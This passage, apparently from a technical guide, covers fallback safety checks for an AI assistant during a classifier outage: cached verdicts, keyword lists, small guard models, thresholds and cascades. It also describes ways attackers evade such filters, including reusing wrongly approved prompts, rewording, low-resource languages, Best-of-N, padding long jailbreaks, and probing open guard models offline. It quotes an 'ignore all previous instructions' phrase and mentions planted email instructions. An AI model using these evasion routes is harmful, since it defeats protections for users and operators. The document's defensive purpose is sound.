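While the safety service is working, the assistant can save each verdict under a hash of the text, the policy version and the classifier version. During an outage, it hashes each new item the same way and reuses any matching verdict. The hash includes both versions because a verdict from an older policy or classifier may now be wrong.

The main difficulty with stored verdicts is that the same text can be safe in one context and harmful in another. "How much would I need?" is harmless after a question about paint and alarming after one about sleeping pills. If the hash covers only the message, the user asking about sleeping pills gets the verdict stored for the user asking about paint. Tool calls have the same problem. The same refund call can be legitimate if the customer asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a planted email.

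Hashing the whole conversation along with the message lets a stored verdict account for context, but then almost no hash matches a stored one. Stored verdicts are therefore most useful for opening messages, which have no history, and for buttons that send fixed text.

Reusing an old "safe" verdict is riskier than reusing an old "unsafe" one, even though the "safe" verdict is much more likely to be correct. In 30 minutes of the example assistant's traffic, a service with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate blocks 810 harmful requests and 1,791 legitimate ones, so more than two thirds of its "unsafe" verdicts are wrong. It allows 177,399 requests, of which only 90, about one in 2,000, are harmful.

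But attackers can seek out the stored "safe" verdicts that are wrong. Someone who finds a harmful prompt that the service once allowed can send it throughout the outage. Someone who knows that the hash ignores context can get a message approved in an innocent conversation and then use it in a harmful one. Wrong approvals can also be harder to undo than wrong refusals. A customer who is wrongly refused can rephrase or contact the shop, but the shop may never recover a refund issued by mistake.

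"Safe" verdicts also become unreliable over time, because a web page that was clean yesterday can carry malware today. An "unsafe" verdict may be out of date too if a hacked page has since been repaired, but blocking that page for another hour does little harm.

The software should therefore reuse stored blocks readily and set strict conditions for reusing stored approvals. The pseudocode below, including its one-hour limit, is illustrative.

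```
local_check(item, conversation):
    text = normalise(item.text)
    if hash(item.raw) in KNOWN_HARMFUL:        return BLOCK
    if text matches BLOCKLIST:                 return BLOCK
    if hash(text, POLICY) in STORED_UNSAFE:    return BLOCK
    key = hash(item.raw, conversation, POLICY)
    if key in STORED_SAFE and age < 1 hour:    return ALLOW
    return NO_MATCH
```

Block checks run first so that an old approval cannot override a newer blocklist entry. The store of "unsafe" verdicts uses normalised text, so it catches repeats with different capitalisation. It should hold only messages that the service judged without conversation context. Otherwise, after one bad conversation, the assistant would refuse to answer "How do I do that?" for everybody. Because so many "unsafe" verdicts are wrong, someone should review the most frequently repeated ones before an outage.

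The operator must also save only verdicts that the service actually gave. Fiddler's default replies don't distinguish unscanned text from clean text, so an assistant that stored those replies would accumulate false approvals.

Most items will match nothing, and the operator has to choose what happens to them. If 20% of the example assistant's legitimate requests have a stored "safe" verdict and the assistant refuses everything unmatched, it answers 35,820 legitimate requests in the 30 minutes and refuses 143,280. If it lets unmatched items through, it serves almost everyone, but the stored approvals make no difference and only the blocklists provide protection. The operator can also pass unmatched items to another check, such as a small guard model.

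### How quickly a local list goes out of date

A local list can miss threats that a live service would catch. For years, the standard protection in Google's Chrome browser relied on a list stored on the device to warn people about phishing and malware sites. Chrome compared each address with the hashes on this list, which the Safe Browsing service updated every 30 to 60 minutes. In March, Google (2024) announced that Chrome would check a list on its servers in real time instead, because most unsafe sites now existed for less than 10 minutes. Many had appeared and vanished between updates. The list was also growing too large for some devices.

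Suppose a site is up for 10 minutes and Google lists it immediately. A device that updates its list every 30 minutes has a one-in-three chance of receiving the new entry while the site is up, and the average device has the entry for 17% of the site's life. With hourly updates, the chance falls to one in six and the average to 8%.

The reported gain from live lookup is much smaller than those numbers suggest. Google expected it to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By that estimate, the old local list was already stopping about 80% as many attempts as the live one would, probably because longer-lived sites account for a large share of them. The 25% is Google's forecast for its own feature. It also compares two lists from the same source, so it leaves out unsafe sites that neither list contained.

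To avoid a live request where possible, Chrome first checks a cache in the device's memory, which, according to 9to5Google, can hold a stored verdict that the address is safe. If it finds none, Chrome encrypts the first part of the address's hash and sends it to a privacy server run by Fastly, a cloud company. Fastly removes details that identify the user and forwards the request to Google.

If several live requests fail in a row, or if the privacy server is unreachable, Chrome stops sending requests for a while and uses the list on the device instead. This is a circuit breaker that switches to a degraded mode. It partly addresses Gabrielson's complaint that fallbacks rarely run, because the local list was Chrome's main check until the upgrade and had been heavily used for years. However, a company network that blocks traffic to Fastly keeps its Chrome users on the local list permanently,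 and Google warns administrators that they may need to allow that traffic.

An AI assistant's blocklist may stay useful longer than a list of phishing sites, because phishing sites are disposable and people keep copying a jailbreak prompt for as long as it works. We can't tell from Google's figures how much longer. If the list comes from the same vendor as the live service, its updates may stop when the service does. A list with hourly updates could then be 90 minutes old by the end of a 30-minute outage.

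Updates can also cause failures. An accidentally blank entry may match every message, and an empty list matches none, as with the guard script that lost its patterns. The software should refuse any update that is much shorter than the last one, test new entries against harmless past messages, and keep the previous list in case it has to revert.

### Keyword filters measured against classifiers

In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) tested a keyword list on 652 conversations, half of them harmful, from ProsocialDialog, a public collection of dialogues labelled for safety. The list, with words such as "suicide", "kill" and "abuse", caught 32% of the harmful conversations, and 95% of the conversations it flagged were harmful. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 50% of the harmful conversations. A check running on GPT-4o mini caught 93%, but only 82% of the conversations it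 flagged were harmful. The keyword list was a baseline in a paper proposing a different method, so the researchers had little reason to improve it.

The 95% precision figure is misleading for an outage because most real traffic is harmless. When half the conversations are harmful, 95% precision and 32% recall imply a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. At that rate, in the example assistant's 30 minutes, the list would catch 288 of the 900 harmful requests and refuse about 3,000 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

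Bakulin and colleagues report far better results for their list of 100,000 word groups. On 9,178 messages, 54% of them harmful or off-topic, it had 90.9% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.38%. At those rates the example assistant would stop 818 harmful requests and refuse about 2,470 legitimate ones. These are the inventors' own results, and their list banned whole subjects. A medical assistant can refuse to discuss cooking or programming, which have distinctive vocabularies, but a general assistant can't.

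They also tested the list against Best-of-N, an attack that sends many random variations of a request until one works. The list cut the attack's success rate from 77.4% to 8.2% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 93.1% to 47.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It did best on GigaChat, whose messages they had used to build it. A list may therefore catch fewer attacks if an operator changes models during an outage.

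*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern list on 29 drafts that were unlike ordinary chat, about a third of them written specifically to evade the list. Precision was 0.733 and recall was 0.688, which is consistent with the list catching 11 of 16 violations and blocking 4 of 13 clean drafts. The paper warns against treating these figures as rates on real traffic.

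*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of 6,178 terms to remove documents about biological weapons risks from a model's training data. A language model had extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers. The list had 98% recall on both test sets, but its precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other. Together with the paper's reported accuracy, these figures imply that the list flagged more than half of the harmless documents.

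| Filter | Tested on | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadhurst and colleagues, short keyword list | 652 conversations, half harmful | 32% | about 1.7% |
| Bakulin and colleagues, 100,000 word groups | 9,178 messages, 54% to be blocked | 90.9% | 1.38% |
| *Comparative Framework Analysis*, pattern list | 29 drafts, many written to fool it | 69% | about 31% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6,178 biology terms | Two sets of scientific documents | 98% | about 54% and 69% |

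The approximate false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. They vary so widely because some tests are much harder than others. A keyword list can easily separate bomb-making from shoe returns, but texts about dangerous and ordinary biology contain nearly the same words.

False blocks also add up over a conversation. With a 1% false-positive rate, a user who receives five answers has a 4.9% chance of at least one false block, and nearly 10% if the filter also checks the user's messages. Bakulin and colleagues found a smaller effect in live use, where the share of sessions with a false block was about 1.8 times the rate per message, because most conversations stay well away from the banned topics.

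### Rewording, other languages and innocent matches

Anyone who guesses that a keyword list is in use can choose other words. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, had a language model reword attacks on simulated assistants without the original trigger words. A filter of eight regexes then blocked noticeably fewer of them. A limit on requests per second remained as effective as before, since it doesn't depend on wording. The test was small, but a larger one seems unlikely to favour the regexes.

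Lists can at least adapt quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a language model one example of each of several jailbreak methods. The model wrote regexes to block them, testing each draft against generated variants and harmless prompts. The regexes cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold. They did much worse on altered versions of the same methods, including ones with translated or misspelled words or text in Morse code. The models tested are now old, but the weakness comes from matching text, so it would apply to any model.

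Checking the reply avoids some of this, because an attacker controls its wording only indirectly. But they can still ask for the reply in code or in another language.

A keyword list also tends to catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a model on 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions from soft to blunt. The model answered 340 of the softest versions and 12 of the bluntest. All the guard models in the study were also weakest on the soft versions, and a keyword list would probably do no better because it relies on blunt words. To find out what a list adds during an outage, an operator should measure its recall only on harmful requests that the model answers.

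Keyword lists miss some harms because the text contains no word worth banning, as with a home address or a copied paragraph. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models over 257,210 sentences that had passed four simpler filters, including a word list from the image company Shutterstock. The guard models flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them, though some of the flags may be wrong. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was meant to detect.

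Coverage usually drops outside English. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) tested how often Microsoft's Copilot assistant blocked questions about elections. The rate ranged from 93% in English to 23% in Greek for the EU elections, and from 96% in English to 20% in German for the US elections. The blocking mechanism isn't public, so keyword lists may not be the cause, but the results show that a large company can apply one policy very unevenly across languages.

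The model's trained refusals may fail in the same languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating harmful prompts into languages with little online text raised their success rate against one widely used model from under 1% to 79%. If current models keep even part of that weakness, a user writing in such a language during an outage faces both a sparse keyword list and a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The operator can detect the language of each message and apply a stricter mode when it has no tested list for that language.

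Keyword lists also match innocent requests. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How to kill a Python process?", an everyday programming question about stopping a program. A list of sexual terms blocks questions about contraception and reports of abuse, so the people it refuses most often include some who badly need an answer. But a match need not lead to a refusal. When a message contains words about suicide, the assistant can show a crisis line number, which is useful even if the match was wrong.

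Keyword matching is also a poor way to count refusals, so an operator who searches a drill's logs for "I can't help with that" will get a misleading served share. Rao and colleagues tested a detector that looked for typical refusal phrases. It scored 71.0 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall, while GPT-4 scored 98.1.

### China's rule on keyword libraries

China has gone further than most countries in writing keyword lists into official requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but it also supports the official filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion.

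The standard's main text requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. Specific numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference". A keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries and cover 17 risks. Eight of these concern what the standard calls socialist core values, among them subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and each should have at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, with at least 100 keywords each. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the provider decides where the remaining 7,500 go. Providers should update the library at least once a week.

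The standard sets no recall or false-positive rate for the library, so a provider could reach 10,000 entries with a list that misses most reworded requests. It does set refusal rates for the model itself, which should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

The standard comes closest to describing a degraded mode in its section on models that run on a user's own device. These models must have a local safety module that reviews generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries", keeps logs, and updates its keywords when the device is connected, so the local check has to work without a network. For hosted services, the standard calls for backup mechanisms for models, tools and other components but doesn't specify what should happen to user requests when a classifier fails. According to Digital Policy Alert,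 a separate Chinese guide on responding to AI security incidents, adopted in September 2025, lists keyword libraries among its technical preparations and recommends emergency drills.

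## A smaller guard model run locally

A guard model classifies a whole message, so it can catch harmful requests that contain no blocklisted words. Several developers publish downloadable guard models, and an operator can keep a small one on its own servers for when the hosted safety service fails. Small guard models need little hardware and respond quickly. Their main drawback during an outage is that they block more legitimate requests than large ones.

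### From text to verdict

Most guard models are language models that a developer has retrained to judge whether text is safe. The software sends the model a prompt, or a prompt and the assistant's answer, and the model returns a short reply. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the harm categories involved (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". The software then extracts the label from the reply. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, does this with regexes. A reply that fits no pattern counts as a missing verdict.

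There is a number behind each label. Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, take the score *s* for "safe" and the score *u* for "unsafe" and turn them into a probability that the item is harmful:

*p* = e^*u* / (e^*s* + e^*u*)

The software blocks the item if *p* exceeds a threshold. For example, if *s* is 2 and *u* is 1, *p* is 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 lets the item through and one of 0.2 blocks it. An operator can move the threshold only if the server software returns these scores along with the text. Qwen3Guard offers a cruder control, with a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe.

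Some newer guard models classify messages without generating text. GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, *GLiGuard*, 2026) takes a list of possible labels followed by the message and scores every label in a single pass. By default, it blocks a prompt if "unsafe" outscores "safe" or if any of its harm categories scores at least 0.5.

A guard model that needs the whole text has to start again each time more of a streamed answer arrives. *SalamahBench* describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that updates its label after every token, so an operator could use it in place of a failed output filter.

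### Memory, speed and spare capacity

The memory a model needs depends on its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Llama Guard 3 8B has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, which take up 14.9 gigabytes. The 1B version takes up 2.8 gigabytes, and Fedorov and colleagues shrank it to 0.4. They removed 4 of its 16 layers and narrowed the others. They stored most parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, and retrained the model with this rounding in place so it could adapt. They also cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a guard model uses.

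The compressed model ran on the ordinary processor of a Motorola phone, without the graphics processor (GPU) that language models usually run on. It took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, which is too slow for checking chat messages, although a server's processor would probably be faster.

Zaratiana and colleagues ran four guard models on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and measured the delay for a single text and the throughput for 256-token texts in batches of 16.

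| Model | Parameters | Delay, 64 tokens | Delay, 1,024 tokens | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 ms | 73 ms | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421 ms | 454 ms | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 426 ms | 486 ms | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85 ms | 314 ms | 20 |

Google's ShieldGemma is the largest model here, but it responds faster than Qwen3Guard because it writes only "Yes" or "No" instead of several lines. An operator can speed up a guard model that generates text by stopping it once it has written its verdict. The company behind GLiGuard ran these tests, and it timed its competitors with a general-purpose library instead of software built for serving many users. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed 2.3 texts a second at every batch size, which suggests a problem with the setup and not the model.

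The example assistant receives 100 requests a second. Checking each prompt and each answer takes 200 checks a second, not counting tool calls. At the speeds above, GLiGuard would use 79% of one A100, and the larger Qwen3Guard would need 11 A100s. Answers are often longer than 256 tokens, and GLiGuard takes more than twice as long on 1,024 tokens as on 256, so one GPU would probably not be enough for it. An operator should plan for at least two or three, and keep the model loaded in memory to avoid a delay when the assistant switches to it.

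### Small and large models of the same family

Developers often release a guard model in several sizes. The table compares sizes within three families by F1 score (out of 100). The false-positive rates come from Meta, the only one of these sources that reports them by size.

| Family and test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's English test | 1B: 89.9, false-positive rate 9.0% | 8B: 93.9, false-positive rate 4.0% |
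| Llama Guard 3, Meta's test, average of eight other languages | 1B: 85.4, false-positive rate 8.1% | 8B: 88.8, false-positive rate 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 1B: 67.0 | 8B: 70.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode, multilingual test | 0.6B: 82.6 | 8B: 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode, same test | 0.6B: 79.9 | 8B: 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma, four public prompt tests | 9B: 65.7 | 27B: 65.9 |

The smaller model usually scores three to five points lower on F1, but its false-positive rate can be more than twice as high. For Llama Guard in English, the rate rises from 4% to 9%. The F1 gap understates this increase because the tests contain a larger share of harmful items than an assistant's real traffic does.

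The compressed Llama Guard did slightly better than the ordinary 1B version in English, with a false-positive rate of 8.4%. In the eight other languages, its false-positive rate averaged 10.9%, against 8.1% for the 1B version. An operator that serves several languages therefore saves memory but wrongly refuses more requests.

The Qwen3Guard figures come from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival model. In loose mode, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 86.8, almost as high as the 8-billion-parameter version. In strict mode, the smallest model scored highest. But loose mode isn't always better. For one language in RTP-LX, a set of multilingual prompts, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4-billion-parameter model 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. The two tests define unsafe content differently, so an operator has to choose the mode using its own labelled examples.

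Tripling the size of ShieldGemma made almost no difference to its scores. The ShieldGemma row combines two studies that share four prompt tests. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter model, and Zaratiana and colleagues tested the 27-billion one. The comparison is probably fair, because both studies also tested WildGuard and their scores for it on three of the shared tests differ by at most 0.2 points.

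Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports a clear lead over Llama Guard on public tests, while Choi and colleagues place ShieldGemma slightly behind the original Llama Guard on prompts. This may be partly because Google used a measure that covers every possible threshold, while Choi and colleagues used F1, which depends on a single threshold. A guard model can rank messages well and still get a poor F1 if its threshold is badly set.

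Model family often matters more than size. In the multilingual test, the smallest Qwen3Guard beat both Llama Guard 3 8B, which scored 75.2, and the newer 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, which scored 63.3. Fedorov and colleagues also compared their models with GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model not trained for the task. It scored 80.5 in English with a false-positive rate of 15.2%, worse than either 1B model. Meta's models had the advantage of training on Meta's own definitions of harm. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that its main model, told to act as a safety check, would do better than a small specialist.

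GLiGuard is the strongest evidence that a very small guard model can perform nearly as well as a larger one. It averaged 87.7 on five prompt tests, against 88.7 for the largest Qwen3Guard, and 82.7 against 84.1 on four answer tests. But it did much worse on XSTest, which includes harmless material that looks harmful, scoring 74.3 against Qwen3Guard's 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's labels by comparing results on these same tests, which added 0.7 points to its prompt average.

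The labels in such tests are open to dispute, so a difference of a point or two means little. Zaratiana and colleagues found a prompt asking for a hit man that the test had labelled safe, and the message "Are you doing well today?" labelled unsafe.

### Speed, safety and usefulness

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues argue that no guardrail can be the best at all three of catching harm, letting legitimate requests through and responding quickly. They scored small classifiers, hosted services and general-purpose models on harmful and harmless prompts. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and the comparison includes the company's products.

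| Check | Harmless role-play instructions (F1) | Long jailbreaks (F1) | Jailbreaks proven on leading models (F1) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt's small classifier, iad-v3 | 61.9 | 79.2 | 99.1 | 0.04 s |
| Llama Guard | 97.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 s |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 99.5 | 77.3 | 7.7 | 0.07 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason first | 97.2 | 76.9 | 98.8 | 7.9 to 8.6 s |

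The small classifier catches nearly all the proven jailbreaks almost instantly, but it blocks many harmless prompts. If every prompt in the role-play set is harmless, an F1 of 61.9 means it blocked about 55% of them. On two sets of ordinary questions and instructions, the same calculation gives false-positive rates of about 5% and 8%, close to those of the small Llama Guard models. Azure's service blocks few harmless prompts but misses many jailbreaks. Claude does well on most tests, but it takes eight seconds to check a message, which is too slow for chat.

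Many guardrails read only a limited amount of text, often about 4,000 tokens, and Kumar and colleagues built the long-jailbreak set to put the harmful part where such guardrails could miss it. Llama Guard's F1 of 49.4 on this set means that it caught about a third of the prompts. The operator can split a long text into pieces and check each one, but this takes more capacity and creates more false alarms. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, splitting a harmless text into 20 pieces gives an 18% chance of blocking it. Splitting also fails when a harmful request only makes sense across two pieces.

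### Jailbreaks, specialist subjects and other languages

Guard models perform much worse when harmful requests are rewritten as jailbreaks. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared plain and adversarial prompts from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 fell from 87.2 on the plain prompts to 60.9 on the adversarial ones, and ShieldGemma 9B's fell from 59.5 to 31.4. The study did not test smaller versions of either model, so it doesn't show how much further their scores would fall.

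Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a sample of errors made by GLiGuard, a very small model. The harmful prompts it missed were mostly stories. One asked for a thriller about a programmer who finds a software flaw, and the long fictional opening apparently hid the harmful request. GLiGuard also had trouble with isolated words and phrases. It classed "Like a gun?" as violence and flagged a harmless request to act as a marketer because it began with "Please ignore all previous instructions". A shopper who tells the assistant to ignore her last message might be refused for the same reason.

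A few guard models catch disguised attacks more often than plain ones. Choi and colleagues found this with Llama Guard 3 on specialist prompts. They suspect that the model detects the strange form of a coded message, such as a cipher, but misses the harm in the plain version.

GLiGuard checks each prompt without the conversation around it. It did not flag a message from someone asking whether to aim for large trucks "since they would probably help me take out more cars", perhaps because the harm is only implied. Some other short messages make sense only with the earlier turns. An operator can send the recent turns along with the new message, but this makes the input longer and adds delay.

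Some of the largest drops in performance are on specialist subjects. Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 financial, medical and legal items that look harmless to a layperson. One asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misleading accounts. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 71.1 on the prompts and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 17.3. A model that Choi and colleagues trained on similar data scored 93.3, and 85.3 when they left the specialist examples out of its training. The smallest model they tested had 7 billion parameters.

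The hosted services in that study did worse than every downloadable guard model. Azure's service scored 14.1 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5. An assistant for a bank or a clinic might therefore gain protection by moving to a local guard model, even in normal operation. But some of the test's labels are questionable. For example, it labels a question about jury selection as harmful because the question asks how to exclude jurors with diverse viewpoints, and reasonable lawyers could disagree with that label.

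Small guard models also lose more accuracy in languages with less training data. The smallest Qwen3Guard trails the largest by 3.2 points in English, but by 5.2 in Russian and in the test's group of less common languages. For Llama Guard, the main loss is an increase in false positives. The compressed model wrongly blocks 13.5% of harmless items in German, compared with 3.2% for the 8B model. Its F1 in Hindi is 78.2, compared with 87.1 for the 8B model. Operators should set a separate threshold for each language, because German customers will be refused far more often if the only threshold is set in English.

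### How much a small model can settle alone

Small and large guard models agree on most items, so many systems use the small one first and send only the hard cases to the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to face detection in 2001, where a first step that took little computation rejected most of an image and the more demanding steps ran only on the rest.

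Lee and colleagues measured how many items need the larger model. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 1B scored 67.0 and the 8B model scored 70.5. A hypothetical perfect router, which uses the 8B model only when it is right and the 1B model is wrong, would score 81.0 and send 5.1% of items to the 8B model. One such item is a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, with an answer that explains how. The 1B model called it harmful, and the 8B model correctly called it safe.

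A perfect router can't exist, because it would have to know the right answer in advance. Lee and colleagues tried sending on the items that the small model found uncertain, meaning those it gave a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. This method's F1 for picking the right items was 29.5 on WildGuardMix, because the 1B model often gives a score close to 0 or 1 to items it gets wrong. A router trained on the model's internal signals scored 54.3 but still made many mistakes.

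Anthropic uses cascades to protect its own models. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ran classifiers on all traffic. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal signals as it works (unrelated to the test items that monitor a safety service). The probe's result determines whether a separate classifier also runs. When Anthropic tuned these systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the probe alone resisted attacks nearly as well as small separate classifiers.

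*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* summarises similar research in which a cascade achieved most of a full classifier's performance with little more compute than the first stage alone. An operator can only use this method if it runs the main model itself, because a company that buys access to someone else's model can't see the signals inside it. The formula also works with only one model, so it stops being useful if the operator switches models during the outage.

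A cascade loses its second stage if that stage is the hosted service that has failed. The router can still mark the hard cases, and the operator can treat those more strictly. If the 5.1% share held for the example assistant, the router would mark about 9,200 of the 180,000 requests in the 30-minute outage. The true number would probably be smaller, because shop customers ask easier questions than those in WildGuardMix.

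### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the example assistant switches to Llama Guard 3 1B for the 30 minutes, and that its 180,000 requests include 900 harmful ones. Meta reports an F1 of 89.9 and a false-positive rate of 9.0% in English, but not the recall. If *b* is the number of harmless test items for each harmful one, recall *r* follows from the F1 score *F* (as a fraction) and the false-positive rate *f*:

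*r* = *F* × (1 + *b* × *f*) / (2 − *F*)

Recall is 89% if half the test items are harmful (*b* = 1), 96% if a third are, and 85% if two thirds are. The calculation below uses 89%.

The 1B model catches 801 of the 900 harmful requests but also blocks 16,119 of the 179,100 legitimate ones, so only 4.7% of the requests it blocks are harmful. The 8B version would catch about 828 and block 7,164 legitimate requests, raising that share to about 10%. If errors are independent, a legitimate refund that needs six checks would have a 43% chance of at least one false block with the 1B model.

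Raising the threshold reduces both false blocks and recall. Meta doesn't publish how the two change together, so the table uses a textbook model in which the scores of harmful and harmless items follow overlapping bell curves of equal width. The 9% row matches Meta's figures, and the other rows are estimates.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
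|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 38 | 35,820 | 2.3% |
| 9% | 89% | 99 | 16,119 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 60% | 364 | 1,791 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 630 | 179 | 60% |

Lowering the false refusal rate from 9% to 1% prevents 14,328 wrong refusals and lets through 265 more harmful requests, or about 54 refusals prevented for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 0.1% prevents only about 6 for each extra miss. The operator can stop at the point where one more harmful request does as much damage as the refusals it prevents. A shop assistant that only answers questions might use the 1% setting. An assistant that can issue refunds should probably keep a stricter setting, at least for requests that lead to a payment.

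At the 1% setting, the small guard model would catch 536 harmful requests. The short keyword list that Broadhurst and colleagues tested would catch 288 and block about 3,000 legitimate requests, more than the guard model would block. The two estimates come from different tests, so the guard model's real advantage could be smaller.

The operator can set the threshold from its own records. For a false-positive rate of about 1%, it runs the small model on 10,000 past messages and picks the score that only 100 of them exceed. Someone should check the top-scoring messages by hand, because a few will be harmful and make the false-positive rate look worse than it is. A target of 0.1% needs a bigger sample, because only 10 of the 10,000 messages would exceed the threshold, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The operator has to repeat the work when it changes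 the model's size or compresses the model, because the scores change too.

### Shared blind spots

Developers often make a small guard model by distillation, training it to reproduce a larger model's scores. Fedorov and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B to train their compressed model this way, which raised its F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training. The small model also learns the larger one's mistakes. If the larger model wrongly gives low scores to requests about hiding haircuts, the small one learns to do the same.

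Training a small model on the hosted service's past verdicts is also distillation. If the service misses nearly all harmful requests about finance, as OpenAI's did in the test by Choi and colleagues, almost none of those requests will be labeled harmful in the training data.

Shared blind spots matter little if the small model only runs during an outage, because the hosted service would have missed the same requests anyway. They matter more if the operator runs both checks together for extra protection. Suppose each check misses 10% of the example assistant's 900 harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss 9. If they have the same blind spots, both miss 90, and the second check adds nothing. Comparing their verdicts is also no longer a useful test of the hosted service, because they agree when both are wrong.

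The two Llama Guard models share some mistakes. The perfect router that Lee and colleagues imagined would still score only 81.0, and all its errors would be on items that both models got wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't test how much of this overlap comes from distillation and how much from the items being hard.

Choosing a model from another developer reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because many developers now use the same few large models to label their training data. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to assign GLiGuard's harm categories. Choi and colleagues used three models from different developers and kept an example only if at least two of them chose the same category, to avoid passing on one model's errors.

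Two guard models can also miss the same thing because both cover only a few types of harm. Zheng and colleagues report that ShieldGemma labeled as safe a message asking how to live unnoticed in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent, and they attribute this to its training on only four types of harm. The operator can find shared blind spots before an outage by collecting harmful requests that the hosted service has missed and running the small model on them. If it misses most of them too, the operator needs a different model or more training examples.

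Attackers can download an open guard model as well, and test prompts on it in private until one gets through. If the hosted service has the same weakness, that prompt may keep working after the outage ends.

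## Fewer features or a less capable model

An operator can also reduce the damage an unchecked answer could do, without replacing the missing check. It can switch off the features attackers misuse most, limit who may use the assistant or what they may ask about, or hand conversations to a model that knows less about dangerous subjects. Most of these limits don't require software to judge individual messages, so they keep working however long the safety service is down. However, they restrict legitimate users as well as attackers.

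Whether to withdraw a feature depends on how much of the harmful traffic uses it. Suppose 5% of the example assistant's legitimate requests ask for a picture, but 30% of the harmful ones do (both figures are made up). Switching off image generation for the 30-minute outage would stop 270 harmful requests and block 8,955 legitimate ones, or about 33 for each harmful request stopped. The small guard model, at its 1% setting, refused only about 3 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. But that model reads only text, so it can check the request for a picture but not the picture itself.

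### What each restriction removes

Limiting the assistant to text removes harmful pictures and recordings, as well as instructions that an attacker has hidden in an image. Blocklists and most small guard models handle only text, so local checks can then cover everything. The restriction is hardest on people who can't easily type or read, such as blind users who rely on voice. An operator can keep speech available for them by transcribing it on its own servers, although transcription errors will hide some blocklisted words.

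Uploaded files are often long and often written by someone other than the user. A guard model may not read far enough to catch an instruction planted on page 40. Blocking uploads closes that route, but a customer can no longer send a photo of a torn shoe, and someone who needs help with a hospital letter has to type it out. Blocking uploads also does little against a determined attacker, who can paste text into the chat.

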